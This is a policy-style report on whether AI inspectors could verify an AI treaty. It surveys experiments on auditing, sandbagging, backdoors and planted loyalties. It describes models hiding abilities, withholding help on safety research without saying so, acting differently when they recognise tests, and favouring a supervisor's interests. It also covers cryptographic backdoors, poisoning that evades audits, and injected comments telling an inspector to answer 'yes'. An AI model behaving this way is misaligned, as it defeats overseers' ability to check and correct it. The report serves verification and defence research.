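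In *MAGPIE* (2025), Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues did count hints, and the results were much worse. They wrote 200 negotiations among three to seven AI agents, each with private information that affected its goals. In one, four parties discuss connecting renewable power to a grid. A commissioner knows that a secret data centre will soon raise demand by 15%, so he needs a quick deal. GPT-5, playing the commissioner, told another party that a new "mega project" was coming.

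Even with explicit instructions on what to keep private, GPT-5 revealed 25% of its private information, 5% outright and 20% through hints. Claude Opus 4.1 revealed 32%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51% and GPT-4 56%. These models are older than the best ones in *POLAR-Bench*, but the task was also harder. An agent that books a medical appointment can leave out the patient's salary, but the commissioner has to press for speed without explaining why, which is itself a clue. An AI delegate that asked to exempt one of B's clusters from inspection would have the same problem.

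The agents were also poor at reaching agreement, although every negotiation had a solution that met all the parties' constraints. With the same explicit instructions, agents running GPT-4, which leaked the most, all accepted the same proposal within ten rounds in 9% of cases, compared with 7% for Gemini and none for Claude.

Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, found a similar trade-off in 4,410 pairings of two agents with a social task, such as writing to a landlord. Llama 3.1 8B shared 25% of the facts that the task required and 0.8% of those it should have kept private. For a reasoning version of Qwen3 8B, the figures were 33% and 2.2%. Leaks rose up to threefold when the conversation grew from one turn to six. Sharma and colleagues call the link between ability and leakage a structural feature of current agents. But they tested only seven open models, none larger than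 70 billion parameters, and several models in *POLAR-Bench* did well at both sharing and withholding. The finding about conversation length is more practical, because A and B can limit the number of turns.

### Bargaining inside a sealed machine

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, but a buyer who has heard the description may no longer need to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that both sides have AI agents negotiate inside protected hardware. The inventor's agent can then reveal everything, because the machine deletes the conversation unless the agents reach a deal. In the paper's economic model, the inventor discloses everything even if the agents make some mistakes. The paper proves this for rational agents, but language models may not behave rationally.

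In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested this with ten models and ten inventions, in 2,000 runs. Each model played the inventor's agent and replied to a buyer's question. Another model scored how much of the invention the reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average was 0.30 when the prompt said the conversation was not in protected hardware and 0.45 when the prompt said it was. When the agent could also call a tool that confirmed the claim, the average rose only to 0.47. When the tool reported a failed check, the average fell to 0.09.

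All ten models became more guarded after the failed check. The successful check raised disclosure in seven models and lowered it in three. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o disclosed about 71% less than it had when given only the claim. The hardware and the attestation were simulated, so the experiment measured only how models react to evidence of security. Bottazzi and Park also treat more disclosure as a sign that a model recognises a safe environment, which may not hold for every model.

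An unsupported sentence in the prompt led models to disclose about 50% more, so A and B shouldn't let their delegates decide whether the machine is safe. Ordinary code can check the attestation and release the secrets only if the check passes. A failed check made every model disclose less, so a party that wanted to stall the talks could try to cause one.

In an earlier experiment, Bottazzi and Park had language models play the board game Diplomacy and let them negotiate secret pacts under the same deletion rule. The models formed fewer and weaker alliances and exchanged fewer messages, although the researchers had expected more alliances.

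### Models as mediators

The strongest evidence on mediation comes from an experiment with human participants. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, recruited 164 people to play an online seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey. An AI played the angry buyer. The two sides argued over a refund, two negative reviews and apologies. Each dispute had an AI mediator, one of 50 human mediators, or no mediator. The AI mediator used two versions of GPT-5, a small one to decide when to step in and a larger one to write the messages.

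The AI mediators were significantly better than the humans at reducing negative emotion, and they suggested more trade-offs, such as a refund in exchange for removing a review. They may also have helped the parties find deals that were better for both sides, when such deals existed, but that result was only marginally significant. The human mediators were novices hired online, so the experiment doesn't show how AI compares with professionals. Hale and Gratch also gave the mediator both sides' stated priorities. A government negotiating an inspection would have reason to misstate its priorities, and in economic theory this incentive limits what a mediator can achieve.

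Other tests use recorded or simulated disputes. Hale and Gratch describe an earlier study in which outside raters preferred a language model's interventions in recorded disputes to those of novice humans. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) used simulated users to test models on online quarrels and found their abilities "promising yet uneven". Closed models such as GPT and Claude did consistently better than open ones, which is awkward for A and B because both would want to examine the mediator's weights.

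### Bias in AI judges

Many of these results depend on a language model as judge, and the choice of judge can change the outcome. Zheng and colleagues had three models check whether the same hostile prompts met their requirements. One accepted 80% of the prompts and the other two accepted 91.7%. In *MAGPIE*, GPT-5 judged every transcript and found that GPT-5 agents leaked the least. That finding may be correct, but Juneja and colleagues would need a second judge to rule out favouritism.

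For a treaty, the more serious worry is that the inspector might treat one country's files more harshly. *POLAR-Bench* is entirely in English, so its scores can't show whether this happens. A and B could test for it by giving the inspector comparable harmless files with English and Chinese comments, changing the names of people and institutions, and reversing the order in which it reads the evidence. If the inspector wrongly flagged 5% of the English files and 8% of the Chinese ones, one side would face 60% more false accusations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, A and B would need about 1,050 files in each language.

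### Tested and proposed tasks

The experiments support giving a strong model a list of facts to withhold, if it can do its job without them. They give some support to AI mediation in small disputes. They count against sending AI delegates to bargain over secrets that shape their own demands, at least with 2025 models.

The evidence that models can compare two sides' secrets is weaker. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that rival research groups could submit their project lists to a sealed model and learn only whether they are working on the same question. They also propose that a public model could read code that its owner won't publish and report whether it meets a user's concerns. They tested neither idea. The closest measured task is the one on shared categories, in which Duddu and He's defended models scored between 64 and 69 out of 100. Those categories were broad and public, and deciding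 whether two secret research programmes overlap is much harder.

In these papers, letting a model settle what each side will disclose in an inspection is still only a proposal. Researchers could test it with an exercise like the UK-Norway ones. They could give two teams invented data centres, secrets to protect and violations to hide, and have a model propose which logs each team should open. Since the researchers would know what each team had hidden, they could count the violations the proposed terms would miss and the secrets the negotiation itself gave away.

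## Auditing experiments: can a weaker inspector examine a stronger system?

Before A and B let an AI inspector read their secrets, both have to test it, and the results apply only to the exact weights they tested. An update could introduce a fault or a backdoor, so they have to freeze the model until they have tested a replacement. B's own models keep improving in the meantime, so even an inspector that starts out as capable as the systems it examines will soon be weaker than they are.

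Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many AI tests into a single index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then. Suppose A and B had certified OpenAI's o1-mini as their inspector when it came out in September 2024 with a score of 137. Seven months later OpenAI's o3 scored 147, and in August 2025 GPT-5 reached 150, which would have put the inspector about 13 points behind in less than a year.

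Testing also takes time. If it takes six months and the certificate then lasts a year, the inspector will be 21 points behind when the certificate expires, even if it was the best model in the world when testing began. It probably wouldn't be the best, because both sides want to examine its weights and the leading developers keep theirs secret.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure what such a gap costs. They set language models against each other in four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which an overseer with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability

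1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. If its rating is 200 points lower, it wins 24% of the time, and if it is 400 points lower, 9%. These ratings measure skill at one game. To find out how much general ability contributes to that skill, the researchers compared them with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's:

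| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a narrated scenario | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right in half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The estimates also assume the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, each checking a model slightly stronger than itself.

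A stronger opponent doesn't always make the overseer's job harder. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because more capable attackers wrote more working flaws. Those flaws were no harder to spot. Even the strongest attackers beat the weakest overseers only slightly more than half the time, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 10%. The estimates come from straight lines fitted to the ratings, so they are probably better for comparing the games than for predicting how often an inspector would succeed. A and B also couldn't use them to find the effect of a 14-point gap, because Epoch AI's index and Chatbot Arena use different scales.

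The games leave out most of the access an AI inspector would have. The overseers see a conversation, a short program or an account of events, but can't examine the opponent's weights, search its logs or repeat its work. The opponents deceive because they are prompted to, and a model that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out.

Extra ability also stops mattering once a player has mastered a task. Engels and colleagues show this with a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by bringing the count to 1, 6, 11 and 16, however intelligent the opponent is. Some of an inspector's work, such as matching a list of declared jobs against a log, may be similar, in which case a frozen model would remain good enough for it.

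Each time A and B replace the inspector, they could also use the old one to help examine its successor. In a mathematical model that Engels and colleagues analyse, dividing a large gap into several small steps can raise the chance of success from about 5% to 95% in favourable cases. But every step has to succeed. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

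### Looking for a hidden objective

In auditing experiments, researchers train a fault into a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. The auditors usually have better tools than the overseers in these games. But they are also often more capable than the models they examine, so the results probably overstate how well an old inspector would do against a new system.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and has had extra training that makes it less likely to admit this. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then makes ten guesses, succeeding if at least one is right. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With tools that used a second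 model to write many varied prompts, it succeeded in 52% to 58%.

Tools that read the target's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, were less useful. They raised success from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on those trained most effectively not to confess. One tool, meant to make the target more honest, reduced overall success to 22%. With it, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 22% to 51% depending on how the researchers had trained the target, and A would not know how B had trained its models.

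The test models may explain some of the failures. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. Its method, which retrains a limited number of the model's parameters, worked on all seven. That is a better result than any in *AuditBench*, but the screening may have removed the subtlest cases.

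Internal activations are more informative when the auditor already knows what to look for. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) found clear traces of three planted objectives, including promoting an invented dessert brand, in two models. But it found them by comparing conversations that showed the objective with others that didn't. An inspector looking for an unknown objective would not know which conversations to compare.

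Access to training data seems to help more. Anthropic gave four teams of people a model with a hidden goal, and three of the teams identified the goal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that attempted the same task using conversation, internal activations and a search tool for the training data. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic found that the agents needed both the search tool and the tools for reading activations to succeed. It had also used this task to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

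Auditors do much better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditor to examine five models. The pair caught all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and didn't flag the two harmless ones.

### Looking for hidden ability

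A treaty might limit what B's models can do, for example by banning models that can plan a serious cyberattack. The inspector would then have to consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could detect it. Most of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute or at FAR.AI, a research organisation.

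One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they concealed their ability on at least one test. The other three were honest. Two of these had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as switching languages, and the third was a small model padded to look larger. A second team had 160 hours of working time to identify the sandbaggers. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and measure internal activations, and it had a smaller honest model for comparison. It classified only one of the five correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for every honest model, and recommended one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy.

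The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models on up to 16 correct answers per test. It classified two of the five models correctly, catching the sandbagger it had recommended and clearing one honest model, but it no longer flagged the other sandbagger. The team had run out of time to retrain that model on the relevant test, and later analysis indicated that this retraining would have exposed the sandbagging.

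The table compares the results by what the auditors could use. The three experiments used different tasks, so rates are comparable only within the same experiment.

| Experiment | What the auditors could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation only | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation with many varied prompts | 52–58% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, easiest models only | Conversation and internal activations | 47% of runs, compared with 40% for conversation only |
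| Anthropic | Conversation, activations and training data | 13% for one agent, 42% for many combined |
| Taylor and colleagues | Answers, prompts and activations | 1 of 5 models |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same, and retraining | 2 of 5 models |

Retraining was more useful than its score of two out of five suggests. A single correct example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which made it a poor way to tell which models were sandbagging. But if the treaty limits ability, A needs to know what a model can do, not whether it was hiding something. Retraining a copy inside the sealed machine would measure that better than testing the model as B presents it.

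This also depends on the capability gap. The correct answers in the experiment came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones under examination. If B's model is better at a task than A's best experts and the frozen inspector, there may be nobody who can write the example. For weapons research, A might also be reluctant to bring a correct answer into B's building. Taylor and colleagues add that they trained their sandbaggers to underperform in a simple way, and that a model that underperformed without being deliberately trained to might be harder to restore. The study covered ten models, counting those in an earlier trial game, and one team of auditors, and they don't claim to have measured a general detection rate.

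### Systems that notice a test

Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which leading models recognised that they were being evaluated and behaved differently. Anthropic has made the scenarios in Petri, its automated auditing tool, more realistic for this reason. An inspector's test results may therefore not apply outside the tests, and a more capable model may be better at recognising an older inspector's tests.

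There is also some evidence of underperformance in real work. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, summarise a report in which OpenAI found that its own systems had in some cases withheld help from internal safety research without disclosing it. GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model, also completed fewer coding tasks when they were presented as safety research. Much of the difference remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases in which the model had stated an intention to hold back. Shenoy and colleagues also cite other researchers who found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research in the systems they tested.

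The OpenAI result suggests that the proposed rule that developers keep their models' reasoning readable would not be enough on its own, because an inspector who looked only for a stated intention would have missed much of the shortfall. Readable reasoning is still useful. Shenoy and colleagues mention another experiment in which access to it helped monitors detect sabotage by several models. But an inspector would also have to compare a model's results on similar tasks. An older inspector could do this, since it requires statistics more than insight.

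The recording system that Cankaya proposed would help here. If A picks past jobs at random from everything B's chips have done, a model can't detect during an ordinary job whether anyone will inspect that job later. Even if the model behaves badly only when it detects no monitoring, those jobs are in the record too.

### Reading a human organisation's records

Much of the inspector's work for A and B would be reading what B's staff have written, rather than examining a model that might outwit it. People don't improve by 14 index points a year as models do, so an inspector that can recognise a misleading planning memo in January can probably still do so in December. An organisation also has to tell its engineers what to build, pay them and give them computing time, which leaves traces that a single model hiding its ability doesn't.

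But records can be hard to judge even without a capability gap. Shenoy and colleagues had one researcher carry out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then repeat them while secretly aiming for a wrong conclusion. This produced 10 honest and 12 sabotaged records. Auditors received the final report, the code, the results and a log of commands and file changes, and had to say whether each record was sabotaged and how. The 25 human auditors had AI assistance and could run their own experiments, but had only 90 minutes of working time per record. The AI auditors couldn't run experiments.

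| Auditor | Chance of ranking a sabotaged record as more suspicious than an honest one | Sabotage methods fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI assistance | 59% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 32% |

Guessing would score 50% in the middle column. The human result is not significantly better than that. With so few experiments, the differences between humans and AI are also inconclusive. When human auditors set their threshold to catch about half of the sabotaged records, they also flagged 31% of the honest ones.

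One reason is that honest research is full of mistakes, dead ends and questionable choices that look suspicious. Unexpected results are also weak evidence of sabotage, because researchers who tried to predict the outcomes of six of the experiments got only about 40% fully right. A saboteur who could choose when to act would be even harder to catch. No human or AI auditor even partially identified any of the methods used in the two attacks that the researcher expected to be hardest to detect.

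This is the closest experiment to what A and B want, and the results are discouraging. The inspector's task would be easier in some ways because it would look for a banned project rather than one bad decision in a permitted project. A project that lasts months also leaves more evidence than an experiment of less than two weeks. But the auditors in this experiment knew that their log was genuine, apart from some known gaps, and that half of the records were sabotaged.

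Newer models generally did better. Across nine AI auditors, the correlation between the Epoch index and the score for identifying sabotage was 0.84, though nine models are too few to establish a rule. A frozen inspector would therefore miss some things that a newer one would find, but it wouldn't get worse at reading what people write. But B could have its newest model write the code and memos, and the inspector would then be examining a stronger system through documents that system had prepared.

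### What could offset the gap

An AI inspector could have far more access than outside evaluators get today. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of AI verification researchers, notes that external evaluators often have few resources and see little of how developers build their models. Inside the sealed machine, B could give the inspector the weights, training data and logs without handing any of them to A. The experiments suggest that the right to retrain a copy of the model and search the training data would be more useful than the right to read activations, at least with current tools.

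Software can also run in many copies. In Anthropic's game, combining many agents raised success from 13% to 42%, which is about what four independent agents would achieve if someone could always recognise the right answer. The gain was modest because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Different auditors complement each other better. In the sabotage experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two methods that no human had noticed, and humans identified one that no AI had. Even so, all the human and AI auditors together failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 methods. A and B could certify several models from different developers, though each model would need its own vetting.

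A machine can keep reading for weeks, unlike a person, but it isn't clear how much the extra time helps. The human auditors' ranking score rose from 51% after half an hour to 59% after an hour and a half, but this could easily be due to chance. The agents in *AuditBench* often failed for reasons that more time wouldn't fix. In two-thirds of the runs in which they had a certain useful tool, they never tried it. Automatic prompting produced better results because it did the exploring for them, so A and B may gain more from a fixed search procedure than from a longer deadline.

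Reliable records matter most because they don't depend on the inspector's intelligence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit by its weakest element. An auditor appointed by a regulator, whatever its legal authority, gets a grade of zero if it runs the developer's own model on logs that the developer reported. Commitments would stop B from rewriting its logs later. A program that compares hashes will work as well in ten years as it does now, but it checks only what its programmers anticipated.

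When A and B do replace the inspector with a stronger model, they can't just keep the old rules. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) did this with an automated code auditor. When only faults the auditor graded as serious counted, the stronger model found 4 of 110 defects, while the old one found 33. When every fault counted, the stronger model flagged 59% of the defects, up from 35%, but also 34% of the correct code, up from 19%. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that more capable auditors gave safe models lower scores, and that the strongest auditor scored safe models almost the same. A model that passed under the old inspector could therefore fail under the new one without having changed.

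A and B would have to reset the thresholds for each new inspector, using test cases whose answers they know. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an automated auditor's findings can depend on the context it receives, so even the same model can give different results if its instructions change. The parties could run the old and new inspectors on the same files for a few months before retiring the old one. If the results differed for a file, the parties would need to find out, without showing the file to A, whether the new model had detected something the old one missed or was only stricter.

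## Model organisms and theory: could both sides trust the inspector itself?

The sealed environment that Shumailov and colleagues propose works only if somebody has already vetted the model and found it capable of the task and free of known backdoors. For A and B, this vetting is most of the problem. Attestation can prove that the agreed weights ran, but each government must first decide whether to trust them.

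| What each side must believe about the inspector | Evidence that could support it | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It is competent | Results on realistic files in which both sides have hidden violations | B's real files may be unlike the test files |
| It favours nobody | Results on matched files that differ only in country, language or who receives the verdict | A bias may appear only on subjects that nobody tested |
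| It hides no instructions from its makers | A full record of its training, which both sides can repeat | Tests of the finished weights may reveal nothing |
| The inspected party can't talk it round | Attacks by experts from both governments | B can keep its best attack to itself |
| It doesn't side with the system it examines | Trials with the same violations in systems that are related and unrelated to it | It may recognise a trial |

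B writes everything the inspector reads, so B has many chances to manipulate it. B could claim in a code comment that lawyers have already cleared a project, or tell the inspector to answer "yes".

Favouritism can also arise without anyone intending it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models as assistants reporting to a human supervisor inside an organisation. The models' recommendations shifted towards the supervisor's personal interests, though nobody had asked for this. An inspector whose prompt identifies it as working for A's defence ministry might therefore be biased against B. A and B can easily check this by having the inspector review the same files with prompts that name A, B, both or neither.

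### Flaws that no feasible test can find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a secret signal appears in its input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on applications not used in training and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. With a similar backdoor in an AI inspector, a few characters in a code comment could turn a "no" into a "yes". Filtering the output wouldn't help, because "yes" is a permitted answer.

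Their first result applies to any such model, but only if the examiner can run the model but not look inside it. The company adds a check for a digital signature. If one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model changes its answer. Someone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ, and cryptographers believe no practical computer can do that. Even someone who has seen inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make new ones.

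A and B would probably have the weights, so the second result matters more to them. In that result, the backdoor stays hidden even from an examiner who has all the weights and the training data. The company trains the model by the agreed method on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To tell this model from one trained without tampering, the examiner would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable.

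This second proof covers only two simple kinds of model that sort inputs into categories, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Language models have dozens of layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods have the same weakness. The proofs also assume an attacker who makes no mistakes. They are weak evidence that anyone could hide a backdoor in a treaty inspector today, but they mean that A and B can't treat an examination that finds no backdoor as proof that the model has none.

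Some obvious remedies for backdoors are unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to the input can disrupt the small changes that trigger a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large these changes are. Noise would also be hard to add to computer code without altering what the code does.

A better remedy is for A and B to generate the random numbers together. A picks a long random number and commits to it. B announces a number, A opens its commitment, and they combine the two. If either side chose its number at random, the result is random. A could refuse to open its commitment if it disliked the result, but B would notice. To confirm that the training used these numbers, both sides would have to repeat it or check a proof of it.

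Once the parties have fixed the random numbers and the training program, a saboteur has to work through the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor can't have cryptographic protection if the hidden rule enters training only through the answers attached to the examples. If the training program can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same program and learn it too, so a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn is also too hard for the training program to install.

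Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

However, the proof assumes that the defender already has examples that trigger the backdoor, and obtaining the first ones may be the hardest part. The proof also doesn't cover training texts that an attacker has constructed around a secret, or a key that someone writes directly into the weights. Joint control of the training would rule out writing a key into the weights, so both governments have good reason to prefer an inspector whose training they witnessed to one that was already trained.

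### Models with planted loyalties

Biologists study diseases in model organisms such as mice and fruit flies. AI researchers use the same term for models they deliberately train to have a fault, to test whether anyone finds it. The auditing experiments with hidden objectives used such models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built some that were secretly loyal to one person, a fault that matters particularly to A and B.

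They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations in which they were supposed to, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about other politicians.

Auditors then tried five standard techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer for it. None exposed the loyalty in any model unless the auditors knew which politician it favoured, even if they knew what triggered it. When they knew the politician, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts. An automated auditor couldn't reliably tell the trained models from untrained ones either. Its results were hard to interpret even when it was given both the politician and the trigger,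 because the smallest untrained model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of the audits.

A and B are better placed than most auditors because each has an obvious suspect. A rate of 17% per attempt might be enough for someone who makes hundreds of attempts, but the rate fell to about 3% or less when Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with many ordinary ones. The auditors would also have to guess what activates the loyalty. With two possible beneficiaries, 1,000 possible triggers and 20 audits for each combination, they would need 40,000 audits. A government could run that many, but it would find nothing if the real trigger was not among the 1,000.

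All these techniques treat the model as a black box. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple measurements of internal activations detected backdoored models, but nobody has established whether this works on models trained to defeat it.

Reading the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each mixture for how suspicious they looked:

| Planted share of the training data | Conversations with the highest rating | Planted conversations among them |
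|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are small, but one correct flag would be enough to start an investigation. A sample of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 planted conversations respectively, so the monitor gave its highest rating to between a third and half of them.

A saboteur could poison a much smaller share of the training data. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding that about 250 planted documents can install a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If A and B trained their inspector on a billion documents, a random sample of a million would have a 22% chance of including any of the 250, so they would have to screen everything. A loyalty should be easier to find than a simple backdoor because it takes more data to install. In these experiments, the loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, while a backdoor with a fixed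 trigger phrase took about 900.

But even a complete reading of the data could miss a trait, because models can pass traits to one another through text that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if both had started from the same base model or a very similar one. A and B should therefore record which model, if any, wrote each training document, and exclude text from models this closely related to the inspector.

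### Where the inspector could come from

If A supplied its own best model, B would get a capable inspector but could not rule out a hidden loyalty to A. Even if A were honest, it would know the model's blind spots better than B did, which would help A when its own facilities were inspected.

An openly published model gives both sides equal access, and outsiders will have examined it too. But B could practise deceiving its own copy before the inspection, a danger of open weights that Shumailov and colleagues warn about. Keeping the weights secret would make the model harder to verify, since they also consider full attestation impractical, or even impossible, without open models and software. A and B could certify several open models and choose one at random on the day of the inspection, so that B would have to prepare to fool all of them. However, inputs that deceive one model often deceive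 others. Developers also usually publish weights without the training data, so openness alone is little evidence against a planted loyalty.

The two sides could instead train an inspector together. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rivals might jointly build an "evaluations bot" that runs experiments on a model and retrains it. The bot would need direct access to the model's weights, which neither side would readily give to the other's officials. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites a precedent for such cooperation, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judge verification research to be one of the easier areas for rivals to share, partly because each side has more reason to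 trust a system it helped to build.

Bucknall and colleagues also warn that either side could insert a "verification backdoor" that lets it fake compliance. They propose developing the system in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This should work well for the output filter and the attestation software, because experts can read the code line by line. It would work less well for the weights, since people looking for flaws would also miss a backdoor like those of Goldwasser and colleagues, and publishing the weights would give B a copy on which to practise attacks.

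Joint training would also be slow, and each side might hold back its best methods. Training that others can repeat exactly may take several times as long, as it did for *OPEN-1B*, but A and B could accept this more easily for one inspector than for all their commercial models. Of the single-model options, joint training probably offers the best evidence against hidden instructions, but it would produce a less capable inspector.

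A third country could supply the model instead. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a neutral party host and run the model, but that wouldn't remove any bias in the model itself. Few countries could train a good enough inspector, and one that could might have its own interests. If it wanted both A and B to slow down, for example, it might tolerate false alarms. Either side's intelligence service could also try to tamper with the training.

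Alternatively, each side could bring its own inspector. A would then not have to trust B's model. B would have to let A's model read its secrets, but the filter would limit what it could pass on. This arrangement requires the least trust in any one model, but the parties need a rule for combining the verdicts.

### Several inspectors

Suppose three inspectors each miss 10% of violations, and their mistakes are independent. A majority misses a violation if exactly two miss it or all three do:

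3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

Models trained on similar data will often make the same mistakes. Suppose three inspectors each miss 10% of violations and decide by majority vote. If half of each inspector's misses are shared by all three and the rest are independent, the majority misses 5.8% of violations. If 80% are shared, it misses 8.1%, which is hardly better than a single model.

The voting rule also matters. The next table adds a 5% false alarm rate for each inspector and compares two cases, one where the inspectors' mistakes are independent and one where all three share half of their mistakes.

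| A violation is reported if | Misses, independent | Misses, half in common | False alarms, independent | False alarms, half in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any inspector flags it | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 9.8% |
| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.01% | 2.5% |

Nobody seems to have measured how much the mistakes of such inspectors would overlap. The nearest evidence is the experiment with sabotaged research, in which no auditor, human or AI, fully identified some of the methods. B would choose violations that are similarly hard to identify. Many open models are also derived from the same few earlier models, so three inspectors with different names could have the same planted flaw.

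A majority vote among inspector models helps protect against a planted loyalty even if the models are otherwise similar, because one disloyal model can't decide the verdict alone. But if A, B and a third country each supply one model, and A's and B's models vote for their own side, the third country's model decides every disputed case.

### When the two sides' inspectors disagree

With only two inspectors, no simple rule is safe. If one flag is enough to establish a violation, A can get that finding whenever it wants. If both inspectors have to flag, B's inspector can block any finding. If disagreement counts as inconclusive, both sides gain by bringing a biased model, and A learns nothing from any inspection.

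Test cases could help detect and penalise such bias. Suppose the parties mix 20 planted violations into the files and suspend any inspector that misses six or more. An honest inspector that misses 10% of violations would be wrongly suspended about 1% of the time, while a biased one that misses 40% would be suspended 87% of the time. But a model that recognised the planted cases could judge those honestly and favour its own side on the rest.

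The real disputes would need a procedure that exposes as little of B's material as possible. A and B could agree on these steps:

1. Both inspectors run again on the same committed files, to rule out a technical fault.
2. Inside the sealed machine, each inspector names the passages on which its verdict depends, reads the other's passages and votes again.
3. If they still disagree, a third model, or a few people who stay confined to the site, read only those passages.
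4. If this doesn't settle the matter, the verdict is "inconclusive", and a new inspection follows within an agreed time.

If the inspectors exchange passages, people would only have to read a few pages instead of the whole archive. But any exchange also gives B's model a chance to persuade A's model, so exchanging passages is safer than exchanging arguments. It also won't help if the inspectors agree on the facts but interpret the ban differently. One may classify a safety experiment as banned and the other as exempt, and only the governments can decide what they meant. Friedman makes a similar point in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of a proposed deal between the United States and China. He argues that even with supposedly "trustless" verification, the parties have to trust classification rules, standards of evidence and the bodies that resolve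 disputes.

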